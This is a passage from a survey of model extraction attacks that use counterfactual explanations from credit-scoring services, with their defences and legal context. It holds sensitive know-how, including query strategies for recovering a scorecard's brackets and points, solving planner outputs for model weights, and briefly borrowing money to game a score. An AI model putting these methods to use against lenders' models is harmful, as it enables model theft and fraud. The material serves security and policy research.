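| Surrogate training, 2020 | an attacker with only labels | counterfactuals, number of queries and class balance |
| DualCF, 2022 | the 2020 attack | which counterfactuals the attacker requests, and how many |
| Clamping, 2024 | ordinary training on the same answers | the loss function only |
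| Tree Reconstruction Attack, 2025 | path finding | the algorithm and the kind of answer |
| Distillation attack, 2024 | the same attacker without counterfactuals | almost only the counterfactuals |

In the first row, the label-only surrogate was also suspiciously weak. The clamping experiment was well controlled, but both attackers had counterfactuals, so it measured the value of a training method rather than the value of counterfactuals. In the tree experiment, both attackers had more than ordinary labels.

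In theory, for a linear model with 20 features, one exact Euclidean counterfactual or about 20 Manhattan ones replace about 200 labels. The attacker has the same knowledge in each case, so the difference comes from the counterfactuals.

### The closest to a matched experiment

The last row of the table comes from *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, 2024). The attacker knows nothing about the training data and sends up to 1,000 random inputs, with each feature between −3 and 3. The target is a neural network with 16 hidden layers, and the surrogate has three. The attacker trains the surrogate either on the random inputs or on their counterfactuals, using the target's output for each point, so both versions have one training example per query.

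The experiments used three datasets: Give Me Some Credit, for predicting financial distress; a credit card fraud dataset; and California Housing, for predicting whether a district's house prices are above the median. The table shows agreement with the target under ordinary training. Agreement rises with the number of queries, so the low and high ends of each range correspond roughly to 50 and 1,000 queries.

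| Dataset | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–76% | 80–85% |
| Credit card fraud | 58–75% | 83–90% |
| California Housing | 57–74% | about 10 points higher |

Counterfactuals also greatly reduced the number of queries needed. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the attacker used 50 counterfactual queries to reach 80% agreement with the target model, but needed more than 1,000 queries without counterfactuals.

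Ezzeddine and colleagues also introduced knowledge distillation as a better way to train the surrogate, teaching it to match the target's probabilities as well as its decisions. On Give Me Some Credit, a surrogate trained on counterfactuals reached 82% agreement after 50 queries with distillation and 300 with ordinary training. Comparing distillation on counterfactuals with ordinary training on random inputs would therefore overstate how much the counterfactuals add. When attackers with and without counterfactuals both used distillation, counterfactuals added 4 to 27 points, depending on the dataset and the number of queries.

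Class imbalance makes the results on two of the three datasets hard to interpret. In Give Me Some Credit, 93.3% of applicants are in the larger class, and in the fraud data 99.8% of transactions are legitimate. If the test records kept these proportions and the target was roughly accurate, a surrogate that always predicted the larger class would have beaten every attack. The paper's dataset descriptions don't mention rebalancing. California Housing doesn't have this problem because it is split at the median into equal classes. There, counterfactuals added about 10 points under ordinary training, and 4 points under distillation at 1,000 queries.

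Counterfactuals may help partly by showing the attacker what real data look like, which would matter less to an attacker who already has realistic records. The service generates them with CounterGAN, a neural network trained to produce realistic records. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured realism by the error another network, trained on real records, makes when reconstructing a point, so lower scores mean more realistic points. On Give Me Some Credit, the random inputs scored 15.6 and their counterfactuals 8.6. On California Housing, the scores were 2.1 and 1.4. But realism can't be the whole explanation, because on the fraud data it barely changed while agreement rose by at least 15 points.

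### Real applicants and the whole input space

Fidelity on test data measures how well the surrogate predicts decisions about people like the real applicants, while fidelity on evenly drawn inputs measures how much of the decision rule the attacker has recovered. If a surrogate misses a decision-tree branch that covers a fifth of the input space but contains only one applicant in a thousand, its fidelity is 99.9% on test data and 80% on evenly drawn inputs. An attacker who wants to predict a lender's decisions will care about fidelity on test data. Anyone who claims to have recovered the whole model should report fidelity on evenly drawn inputs, as Khouna and colleagues did.

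Counterfactuals can help an attacker match a model's decisions on real applicants more than across the whole input space. In the 2024 experiment, the attacker without counterfactuals trained on random queries, which cover the input space evenly but are poor examples of real applicants. The experiment measured success by agreement on a separate set of records. On evenly drawn inputs, that attacker might have done much better, and the counterfactuals' advantage might have been smaller.

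### What should count as a query

The natural unit for counting queries is a request to the service, because attackers pay for requests and providers can limit them. The total should include second-round requests, such as those in DualCF, and every label request used to refine an answer.

The number of requests doesn't measure how much information each answer contains. A label is one of two values, while a counterfactual for a model with 20 features contains 20 numbers, and a service that returns five alternatives provides 100. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size and precision of each response and the number of alternatives, along with the number of requests. The provider does the computation for each answer, so it shouldn't be counted toward the attacker's queries.

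They also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries. Counterfactuals may save many queries at 80% fidelity but few at 95%, or the reverse, and a single result at the largest query budget can fail to show this difference.

### CUTPURSE and the strength of the baseline

Marginal leakage also depends on how well an attacker can do without explanations. Magara and colleagues showed this in an experiment that used no counterfactual explanations. They started from Autolycus, an attack that chooses its queries using two other kinds of explanation, SHAP and LIME. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the prediction, which ranks the features by importance. LIME also ranks features, but it divides each continuous feature into bins and reveals the edges of the bin that contains the input.

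Autolycus uses the ranking to decide which features to change and the bin edges to decide what values to try. Magara and colleagues tested these two uses separately on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model. Each attacker could make up to 1,000 queries, or 100 for the smallest dataset, and received class probabilities as well as labels. For each combination, they trained ten target models on different splits of the data and gave the attackers being compared the same starting inputs and query limits.

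Choosing features by SHAP or LIME rankings made no systematic difference to fidelity compared with choosing them at random. SHAP's rankings changed fidelity by −0.16 points on average and LIME's by −0.64, and both 95% intervals included zero. Bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a crop dataset with seven continuous features.

But the edges reveal nothing about the target model. By default, LIME places them at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate almost the same edges. In the 12 combinations where the edges clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked 0.7 points better on average. For two of the model types on the crop data, one example per class was enough to match the service's edges. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points, only when the attacker's data covered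 fewer than half of the classes.

Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, which never requests an explanation. It calculates its own edges, generates varied queries and searches for the boundary by bisection.

| Attack | Explanations used | Average fidelity | Logistic regression on crop data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | none | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| Autolycus, edges withheld | ranking | 69.6% | 39.5% |
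| Autolycus | ranking and edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Basic search with own edges | none | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| CUTPURSE | none | 80.1% | 91.6% |

Explanations appear to add 7.5 points over the basic search, but they add nothing over the same search using the attacker's own edges. CUTPURSE beats Autolycus, the explanation-guided attack, by 3.8 points overall. It was 6.9 points better on the four datasets with continuous features and 2.5 points worse on the two purely categorical ones. A fair test of how much extra information explanations leak therefore needs the strongest available attack without explanations as its baseline. The label-only attacker in the 2024 counterfactual experiment sent random inputs and never searched for the boundary, so that experiment probably overstates what counterfactuals add.

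Counterfactuals are harder to replace than bin edges. An attacker can calculate percentiles from the data alone, but must query the target to find a counterfactual, because it depends on the target's decisions. Bisection can produce a similar boundary point, but it requires several labels. CUTPURSE uses eight queries per search, and with a budget of 100 queries it sometimes did worse than Autolycus even without the edges, because boundary searches could take up 40 of those queries. Counterfactuals provide such points immediately, so they probably help most when queries are scarce. Giving CUTPURSE a counterfactual service and keeping everything else the same would test this.

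### Differentially private counterfactuals

Changing the counterfactuals can at best eliminate the extra information they leak beyond the labels, because an attacker can ignore them and use the labels. Earlier sections discussed defences that change the distance measure, keep counterfactuals away from the decision boundary, or explain only refusals. Ezzeddine and colleagues instead added noise when training the counterfactual generator.

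Their method uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a program's output. A randomised procedure R is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[R(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10% of its value. To achieve this, the training program caps the influence of each record on every update to the generator and then adds random noise. Because the noise enters during training, an attacker can't remove it by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers.

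The next table shows the surrogate's agreement after ordinary training on private counterfactuals and how privacy changed the counterfactuals. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features.

| Dataset | Agreement, 50–1,000 queries | Average rise in probability of the wanted decision | Average distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 60–81% | 0.24 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 17.0 |
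| Credit card fraud | 52–79% | 0.70 → 0.45 | 35.3 → 10.5 |
| California Housing | 57–67% | 0.63 → 0.68 | 3.9 → 1.0 |

With few queries, private counterfactuals reduced agreement on Give Me Some Credit most of the way to the level without counterfactuals, and on the fraud data to 6 points below that level. With the most queries tested, they still added about 4 or 5 points on these two datasets. On California Housing, agreement was 7 points lower with private counterfactuals than with random inputs. An attacker who noticed this could train on the random inputs instead, so the real marginal leakage there is zero rather than negative.

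The harm to users is clearest on Give Me Some Credit. An applicant with a 30% chance of the wanted decision would, on average, reach 54% by following an ordinary counterfactual but only 42% by following a private one, which would not be enough if approval required 50%. On California Housing, the private counterfactuals were better on two measures, since they were closer to the input and raised the probability slightly more. However, they were less realistic. Their reconstruction error was 2.0, about the same as that of the random inputs, compared with 1.4 for ordinary counterfactuals. This supports the idea that realistic examples had helped the attacker. All these measurements are for random inputs, so they don't show how good the advice would be for real applicants.

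In a follow-up, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of noise and also tried adding it to the target model's training. On California Housing, the attack reached 80% agreement after 1,000 queries without any noise. With noise levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the generator, it reached 78%, 75% and 72%. At the highest level, the average probability gain from following a counterfactual dropped from 0.49 to 0.06. The noise removed most of the counterfactuals' effect on the decision, but agreement fell by only 8 points and stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing.

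Adding noise to the target model helped somewhat. At a noise level of 0.1, the best attack reached 76%, and adding noise to the generator as well reduced this to 70%. But a noisier model makes worse decisions about everyone, including people who never ask for an explanation. On a second dataset, where the task is to predict from brain recordings whether someone's eyes are closed, the highest noise level reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 85% and the share of positive cases it found from 90% to 66%.

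Oksuz and colleagues point out that differential privacy is designed to protect the people in the training data, not to keep the model secret. An attacker can still copy a model trained this way. The formal guarantee doesn't limit how closely the copy can match the original, so the evidence that private counterfactuals hinder extraction is purely experimental. Making small changes to explanations can also have little effect. In one image experiment covered by the review, it reduced the success of an extraction attack by less than one percentage point.

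*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a different countermeasure for models made of logical rules. In these models, an explanation such as "refused because income is below £20,000 and there is no guarantor" reveals the decision for everyone who meets both conditions. The paper's method, Faithful Defense, selects explanations that are completely accurate but together reveal as little as possible about the decision boundary. However, it doesn't produce counterfactuals.

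### Watermarked counterfactuals

Guo and colleagues object to defences that make counterfactuals less useful. Their method, CFMark, is meant to prove extraction afterwards rather than prevent it. The service shifts each counterfactual slightly so that a surrogate trained on the shifted points will be unusually confident about them. The owner can later test a suspected copy for this pattern.

To find a suitable shift θ for a counterfactual c, the service simulates a thief's model f1, trained on the shifted counterfactuals, and an innocent model f2, trained without them. With F as the target model, it chooses θ to maximise

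λ1·log(f1(c + θ)/f1(c)) − λ2·KL(F(c + θ) ‖ F(c)) − λ3·log(f2(c + θ)/f2(c))

averaged over many counterfactuals. The first term rewards shifts that make the thief's model more confident. The second penalises any change in the target's own probabilities, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The third discourages shifts that would also make an innocent model more confident. Since f1 depends on the shifts, the program alternates between training the simulated models and adjusting θ, for 50 rounds.

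To check a suspect model, the owner queries it with pairs of shifted and original counterfactuals. The owner concludes that the model was trained on the watermarked answers if its probabilities for the shifted counterfactuals are higher by more than a set margin, usually 0.05, and the excess is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Guo and colleagues tested CFMark on 1,800 surrogates, each built with at most 128 queries. They used four datasets and three programs for generating counterfactuals. A third of the surrogates came from the 2020 attack, a third from DualCF and a third from labels alone. CFMark was supposed to flag the first two groups. The table gives its F1 scores.

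| Dataset | DiCE | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Credit default | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| HELOC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Business loans | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

CFMark's average F1 score of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the surrogates were positive cases and flagging every model would score 0.80. CFMark's average with C-CHVAE is also 0.80. With DiCE it averages 0.95, which is clearly better than flagging every model.

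False accusations are the greater risk in practice, since most models an owner might test will be innocent. Without the third term in the formula, CFMark wrongly flagged 48 of 50 label-only surrogates on the credit data with DiCE. With it, the number fell to two or zero, depending on λ3. Two of 50 is a 4% false-positive rate. At that rate, if one in 100 suspect models is a copy and the test detects every copy, only about a fifth of the models it flags will be copies. The innocent models in this experiment were also surrogates of the same target, so the results don't measure how often CFMark would flag a model that a competitor had trained on its own data.

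On average, CFMark made counterfactuals only slightly less useful to users. The share that changed the decision fell by 1.3%, and the distance from the original input rose by 1.6%. In the worst case, on HELOC with C-CHVAE, the share fell from 100% to 94%, so about one applicant in 17 would have followed advice that didn't work. CFMark can shift every continuous feature by up to 5% of its range, or £5,000 for incomes between £0 and £100,000. It may therefore turn advice to change one feature into advice to change several, but Guo and colleagues didn't measure this.

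The watermark survived two common attempts to remove it. Further training of the surrogate had almost no effect on detection. Deleting up to about 60% of the surrogate's connections left more than 75% of surrogates detectable, and deleting that many also made them less faithful. The tests didn't include an attacker who corrects the counterfactuals before training. Such an attacker might remove much of the shift by using a few labels to move each counterfactual back to the true boundary.

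Detecting a watermark also requires access to the suspect model's probabilities. A company that sells predictions from a stolen model may provide them, but Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarks are ineffective against someone who uses the copy only internally. A fraudster rehearsing applications in private, for example, has no reason to let anyone query the copy. Watermarking is therefore more useful against commercial theft than against this kind of private use.

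### Query monitoring

A provider can also limit the number of requests per customer or look for unusual patterns in them, without changing the explanations. Some detectors compare the distribution of a customer's queries with normal use, which can expose attacks that send many artificial inputs or use each answer to choose the next query.

Aïvodji and colleagues argue that such monitoring would not work well against their attack, because its small batches of queries can look like ordinary use and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Their smallest batch, 100 queries, produced fairly faithful copies, and a business customer might send that many in a normal day. Limiting query volume would not protect a linear model that can be recovered from a single exact counterfactual.

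Oksuz and colleagues classify the evidence for query limits and auditing as partial or indirect. They accept that limits make an attack harder, but conclude that providers can't rely only on restricting query volume when each answer reveals so much. Limits work best when labels are the only output, or when the model is complex enough that even counterfactual attacks need thousands of queries. Limits also affect honest users, such as an adviser checking options for many clients or an applicant comparing several ways to qualify. None of the experiments on counterfactual extraction measured how many attackers a monitoring system would catch or how many honest users it would block.

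## What the attacks mean for lenders and platforms that offer recourse

The attacks in the earlier sections work against a service that accepts any input and returns a counterfactual. The closest tools available to consumers today are credit-score simulators and target-score planners. A simulator estimates how a change, such as paying off a card, would affect someone's score. A planner works out how to reach a score the person wants, so its advice is a kind of counterfactual.

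Both tools concern a credit score, which is only part of a lender's decision. FICO, whose score 90% of the top US lenders use, tells consumers that each lender has its own policies and that most lenders also consider other information. Someone who copied the scoring model exactly would still not know which applicants a particular bank refuses.

### What simulators and planners reveal

FICO released a simulator for mortgage brokers and lenders that applies the actual FICO algorithms to hypothetical changes in an applicant's credit report, such as a paid-off car loan or a deleted collection account (FICO, 2024). In February 2026 it released a consumer version for Premier subscribers, who can test how paying down a card or applying for new credit would affect several of the scores used in mortgage lending (FICO, 2026).

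An attacker cares most about where a credit score simulator gets its input. Experian's *How Does a Credit Score Simulator Work?* explains that some simulators start from the user's real credit report and others from information the user types in. SoFi's *A Guide to How a Credit Score Simulator Works* describes one of the latter, FICO's score estimator, where users enter how many credit cards they have, when they opened the first one and whether they have missed a payment. Anyone can invent these answers, but the result is only an estimate from a short questionnaire.

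Score planners usually work from the person's actual credit report. With FICO's Score Planner, someone with a score of 695 can ask how to reach 725 in six months. Chase offers its customers a plan from Experian that may tell them to pay down a particular account until the balance is below $100. A figure that exact could help an attacker locate a threshold in the scoring model. Some planner designs instead give a percentage range by which to reduce the balance, partly to hide the scoring algorithm.

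The service most like a recourse API is Equifax's Optimal Path™, which lenders and financial apps can build into their own websites. The consumer chooses a target score and a period of 3 to 12 months. Every 30 days, the service returns an updated list of nine tasks, with an estimate of how much each would change the score. Equifax (2026) also made the planner free to US consumers through its own app. Both versions use the consumer's current credit file.

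### What a plan says about the score

*Optimal Path Planning for Consumer Credit Score Improvement* (Miller, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) describes an Equifax prototype that looks for the shortest feasible step that raises a score by a chosen amount. This is a closest-counterfactual problem with an unusual distance measure, in which a change counts as short if similar people often make it. To build the measure, the researchers compared January and February 2018 credit files for a 1% sample of US consumers, grouped consumers with similar files, and calculated how much each of eleven attributes tended to change within a group.

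The lender from the first section, who approves when 3·x1 + 4·x2 is at least 10, illustrates what such a plan reveals. The applicant at (1, 1) needs 3 more points. If savings among similar people typically change twice as much from month to month as income does, and the two change independently, the shortest step is about £1,200 more income and £6,600 more savings. An attacker who assumed Euclidean distance would conclude that savings count more than five times as much as income, when the true ratio is 1.33.

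The hidden distance measure therefore protects the weights from someone who sees only one plan, but two plans can be enough to get around it. If income is the more changeable feature in another group, an applicant there who also needs 3 points gets a plan of about £6,900 more income and £2,300 more savings. The attacker knows how many points each plan is worth, because the user chose the target. With a1 and a2 as the unknown weights, this gives two equations:

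0.123·a1 + 0.658·a2 = 3 and 0.692·a1 + 0.231·a2 = 3

Their solution is a1 = 3 and a2 = 4, which the attacker can find without knowing the distance measure. For a linear score with eleven attributes, eleven sufficiently different plans would be enough. Plans for people in the same group tend to point in similar directions, so the attacker would need plans from several groups.

The estimated effects of individual tasks can reveal even more. In a sample plan from *Actionable and Feasible* (2021), a later description of the Equifax method, reducing the share of available credit in use from 17% to 16% adds 0.84 points, and paying down an overdue balance by 5% adds 0.63. If the score were linear, each figure would give the attacker one weight directly, as a gradient does. If the score isn't linear, the figures apply only to files close to that person's.

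However, an attacker who recovered the prototype's exact formula would not have Equifax's score. To keep the prototype simple, Miller and colleagues replaced the real score with a linear approximation that accounts for 82% of the score's variation. A planner built this way gives slightly worse advice but does not expose the real model. FICO's mortgage simulator lacks this protection because it uses the real algorithms.

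Two features of the prototype would help an attacker if a company exposed them. The method can run in reverse to find the changes that would lower a score to a given level, which amounts to two-sided counterfactuals. It can also keep each attribute between a lower and an upper limit. The Tree Reconstruction Attack depends on such limits, but in the prototype the company sets them.

### Real applications and invented profiles

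A formal loan application is a poor way to extract a model. The lender checks the applicant's data, so an attacker can't vary income and savings at will. Repeated applications can also lower the applicant's credit score. Refused applicants usually receive reasons instead of a counterfactual. Even if the lender did give counterfactuals, an attacker would need something like 100 real people whom the lender had refused to get 100 of them.

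Planners and simulators allow more queries, but mostly about real files. A consumer who used Equifax's planner for a year would receive about 108 tasks, all based on one slowly changing file. A company that offers the planner to 10,000 customers could collect 90,000 tasks a month, based on 10,000 different files. A mortgage broker with a simulator can also raise or lower a balance step by step to see when the score changes. The greatest risk of extraction therefore comes from business customers, whom the provider can identify and bind by contract.

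Developers can also get counterfactuals from cloud software. Microsoft, for example, has built DiCE, the program used in the 2020 attack, into the Responsible AI dashboard of its Azure Machine Learning service. Users of the dashboard are normally inspecting their own model and have no need to extract it. Extraction would become a risk if they offered the same function to the public.

The next table compares what each attack needs with what each kind of access provides. The last column describes an interface that both accepts invented profiles and returns counterfactuals, which none of the consumer services above does.

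| Attack and main requirement | Loan application | Simulator on a real file | Planner on a real file | API for invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving, 2016: scores for chosen inputs | no | partly, for changes to real files | partly, through point estimates | yes, if it returns scores |
| Surrogate training, 2020: chosen inputs and two-sided counterfactuals | no | no | no | yes, if it also explains approvals |
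| DualCF, 2022: counterfactuals accepted as new queries | no | no | no | yes, if it also explains approvals |
| Clamping, 2024: one-sided counterfactuals near the boundary | only if many refused applicants pool counterfactuals | no | partly, if many users pool their plans | yes |
| Tree reconstruction, 2025: a complete search inside any box | no | no | no | only if users can limit every feature and the search is exact |
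| Linear recovery, 2026: a linear model and exact counterfactuals | no | no | partly, if the score is linear | yes, for a linear model |

A company can offer recourse without accepting queries about made-up applicants. It could tie each explanation to a verified application, or let people explore changes to their own file but not create a new one. Honest users would lose little, because most of them want to know about their own prospects.

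### Extracting a scorecard

Otto and colleagues note that banking regulators emphasise documentation and transparency, which favours linear models. But a traditional credit scorecard, which adds up points for the bracket each feature falls into, is linear only in its points. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 40 points on this scorecard:

| Feature | Low bracket | Middle bracket | High bracket |
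|---|---|---|---|
| Income | below £20,000: 0 points | from £20,000: 15 points | from £40,000: 30 points |
| Savings | below £5,000: 0 points | from £5,000: 10 points | from £15,000: 25 points |

An applicant qualifies with an income of at least £20,000 and savings of at least £15,000, or with an income of at least £40,000 and savings of at least £5,000. On a graph of income against savings, the boundary is a staircase in which each segment is parallel to one of the axes, as in a decision tree.

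The attack on linear models infers the wrong rule here. For someone with an income of £10,000 and savings of £2,000, the closest counterfactual under Euclidean distance is an income of £20,000 and savings of £15,000, which is a corner of the staircase-shaped boundary. An attacker who treated it as a point on a straight boundary would infer a rule that approves an applicant with £40,000 of income and no savings, but the lender gives that applicant 30 points and refuses the loan.

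The Tree Reconstruction Attack by Khouna and colleagues can recover a scorecard's stepped decision boundary, but only if the service lets the attacker choose the range of feature values it searches for a counterfactual. For a scorecard with ten features, each split into three brackets, the attack could take more than 100,000 queries.

Even a perfect copy of the decisions wouldn't reveal the original scorecard's points. A scorecard that gave 1 point for each middle bracket and 2 for each high one, with a pass mark of 3, would approve the same people as the original. The original points may be worth more to a competitor than the decisions, because lenders can also use them to estimate how likely someone is to default and to set interest rates.

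An attacker can work out a scorecard's points from the scores it returns. Suppose a simulator accepts invented profiles for the ten-feature scorecard and returns the total score, and that a higher bracket always earns more points. The attacker queries a profile with the lowest value of every feature, then raises one feature at a time to its maximum, which takes 11 queries. Bisection then locates each of the 20 thresholds to within about a thousandth of the feature's range, using ten queries per threshold, and the size of each jump in the score gives the points. The whole scorecard takes about 211 queries. An attacker who already knew the brackets would need only 21, one for the starting profile and one for each higher bracket.

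For this kind of model, a lender who worries about extraction should pay more attention to scores than to counterfactuals. A public tool that gives exact scores for invented profiles would be easier to exploit than one that tells each refused applicant how to qualify.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a scoring formula of this sort in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent also suggested the customer's credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

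An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose much more: the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. For a scorecard, the formula and the full set of intervals and values together make up the model. The expert also asked for a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the company's answer.

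The CJEU didn't adopt this list. It held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

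Such an account is close to a counterfactual. The judgment mentions this form of explanation as something a national court could find sufficient, but doesn't require it. It also doesn't require the closest counterfactual or an exact threshold. A lender could perhaps comply by explaining that an income about a quarter higher would have changed the result. This would help the applicant and give an attacker only a rough location for the boundary.

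The judgment also creates no duty to answer repeated queries. The right covers decisions about a person's own data, so it does not entitle anyone to explanations for invented profiles. The GDPR's preamble refers to exercising the right "at reasonable intervals".

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to disclose more because doing so would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected automatic exemptions, including an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

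Research on extraction could matter in that weighing, but it doesn't support a blanket refusal. One rounded explanation reveals very little about a scorecard. A lender would have a better case against disclosing exact brackets and points, or against giving an exact Euclidean counterfactual for a linear model, since a single such counterfactual can reveal the complete decision rule. Access conditions may also affect whether the model counts as a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company that let anonymous users submit unlimited invented profiles might struggle to show that it had.

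These duties can apply to credit bureaus as well as lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to explanation. People can ask a company to explain a decision that significantly affects them if the company based it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The company must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by machine. Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals or repeated queries.

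Its starting date is not entirely clear. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and later amendments left that date unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. But the amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the first three sections of Chapter III, as they apply to the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

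Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies credit assessment as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR right already applies either way.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

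According to Miller and colleagues, US rules require a company that provides a credit score to also provide the key factors that affected it. FICO lists these in order of influence. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, separately requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. A typical reason might be that the applicant's card balances are too high, but the lender doesn't have to say how much lower they would need to be.

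The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms must give applicants specific reasons, just as other lenders must. The circular interpreted an existing duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so the duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

Miller and colleagues consider such factors a poor guide to action. The most damaging item on a report may be a missed payment that will take a year to drop out of the relevant period, while a less important item could be easy to change. These factors also seem of little use for extraction, like the feature rankings that Magara and colleagues tested.

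None of these European or American laws requires a lender to provide a counterfactual or to run a service that answers repeated queries. Companies that offer planners and simulators do so voluntarily and can decide who may use them and how often.

### Who would want a copy

A copied credit model has limited value to a competitor that wants to save the cost of developing its own. To use the copy, the competitor needs the same data about each applicant, much of which comes from credit bureaus. The copy also repeats the original's mistakes and goes out of date when the lender updates its model. A regulated bank would also have to document how it developed a model that it had taken from someone else. The competitor might gain more by using the copy to predict the lender's decisions, for example to advertise to people the lender would narrowly refuse.

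Applicants could use a copy of the model to game the score. Someone with an income of £25,000 and savings of £12,000 gets 25 points on the scorecard above. If they borrow £3,000 from a relative for a week, their savings move into the top bracket and they reach 40 points. They are no more likely to repay the lender, but the money will be there if the lender checks their bank balance that week. The lender could prevent this by using the average balance over several months, which is harder to manipulate even for people who know the rule.

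Even a single counterfactual can invite applicants to raise their score without reducing their risk, for example by telling them that £3,000 more in savings would be enough. With a copy of the model, people can look for ways to do this before they apply, and a website could offer them to thousands of applicants at once. But many changes that raise a score do reduce risk, and the purpose of recourse is to encourage them. Miller and colleagues distinguish between paths that lead to lasting improvement and those that raise a score briefly before the consumer becomes overextended.

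Auditors have a legitimate use for a surrogate. Journalists or researchers who suspect discrimination could test millions of matched profiles on it without sending them all to the lender, but they would have to allow for its errors. If a surrogate agrees with the target on 96% of applicants in each of two groups, its approval rate for each group can be wrong by up to 4 percentage points, and the gap between the groups by up to 8. An auditor who found a gap of 5 points would need to confirm it with queries to the real model. Data protection authorities have less need for extraction, because the GDPR lets them demand the information they require from the company.

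Applicants may also want to know their chances before they apply. If they pooled their refusals to build a surrogate, as Dissanayake and Dutta suggest, ordinary training would tend to make it predict approval too often, so some would apply and be refused. A simulator run by the scoring company gives a more reliable estimate of the score, and using it doesn't affect the score. If lenders offered similar checks for their own decisions, honest applicants would have little reason to reconstruct the model.

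### Publishing the score

A company that publishes its scoring rule has nothing left for an attacker to extract. SCHUFA, a large credit bureau, moved in this direction in 2025, when it announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, with points that consumers can see and add up themselves. This suggests that SCHUFA values being able to explain the points more than keeping them secret.

SCHUFA's publication of its scoring criteria doesn't show that a lender could do the same. SCHUFA's business also rests on its data about people's accounts and payments, which a competitor can't copy by learning the points. A lender that published its own approval rule would tell rivals exactly whom it accepts. If people adjusted their behaviour to the published criteria without becoming more likely to repay, the score would predict defaults less well, but it would take several years of repayment data to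 detect this.

### Evidence from real services

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone copying a commercial credit model through a recourse service, simulator or planner. The published attacks used models the researchers had trained themselves, even when those models ran on commercial platforms. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that lenders are safe, because a thief who used a copy privately would leave little trace beyond unusual queries. But it is consistent with the limited access that existing services offer, since most work from real credit files and return a score or a short list of tasks.
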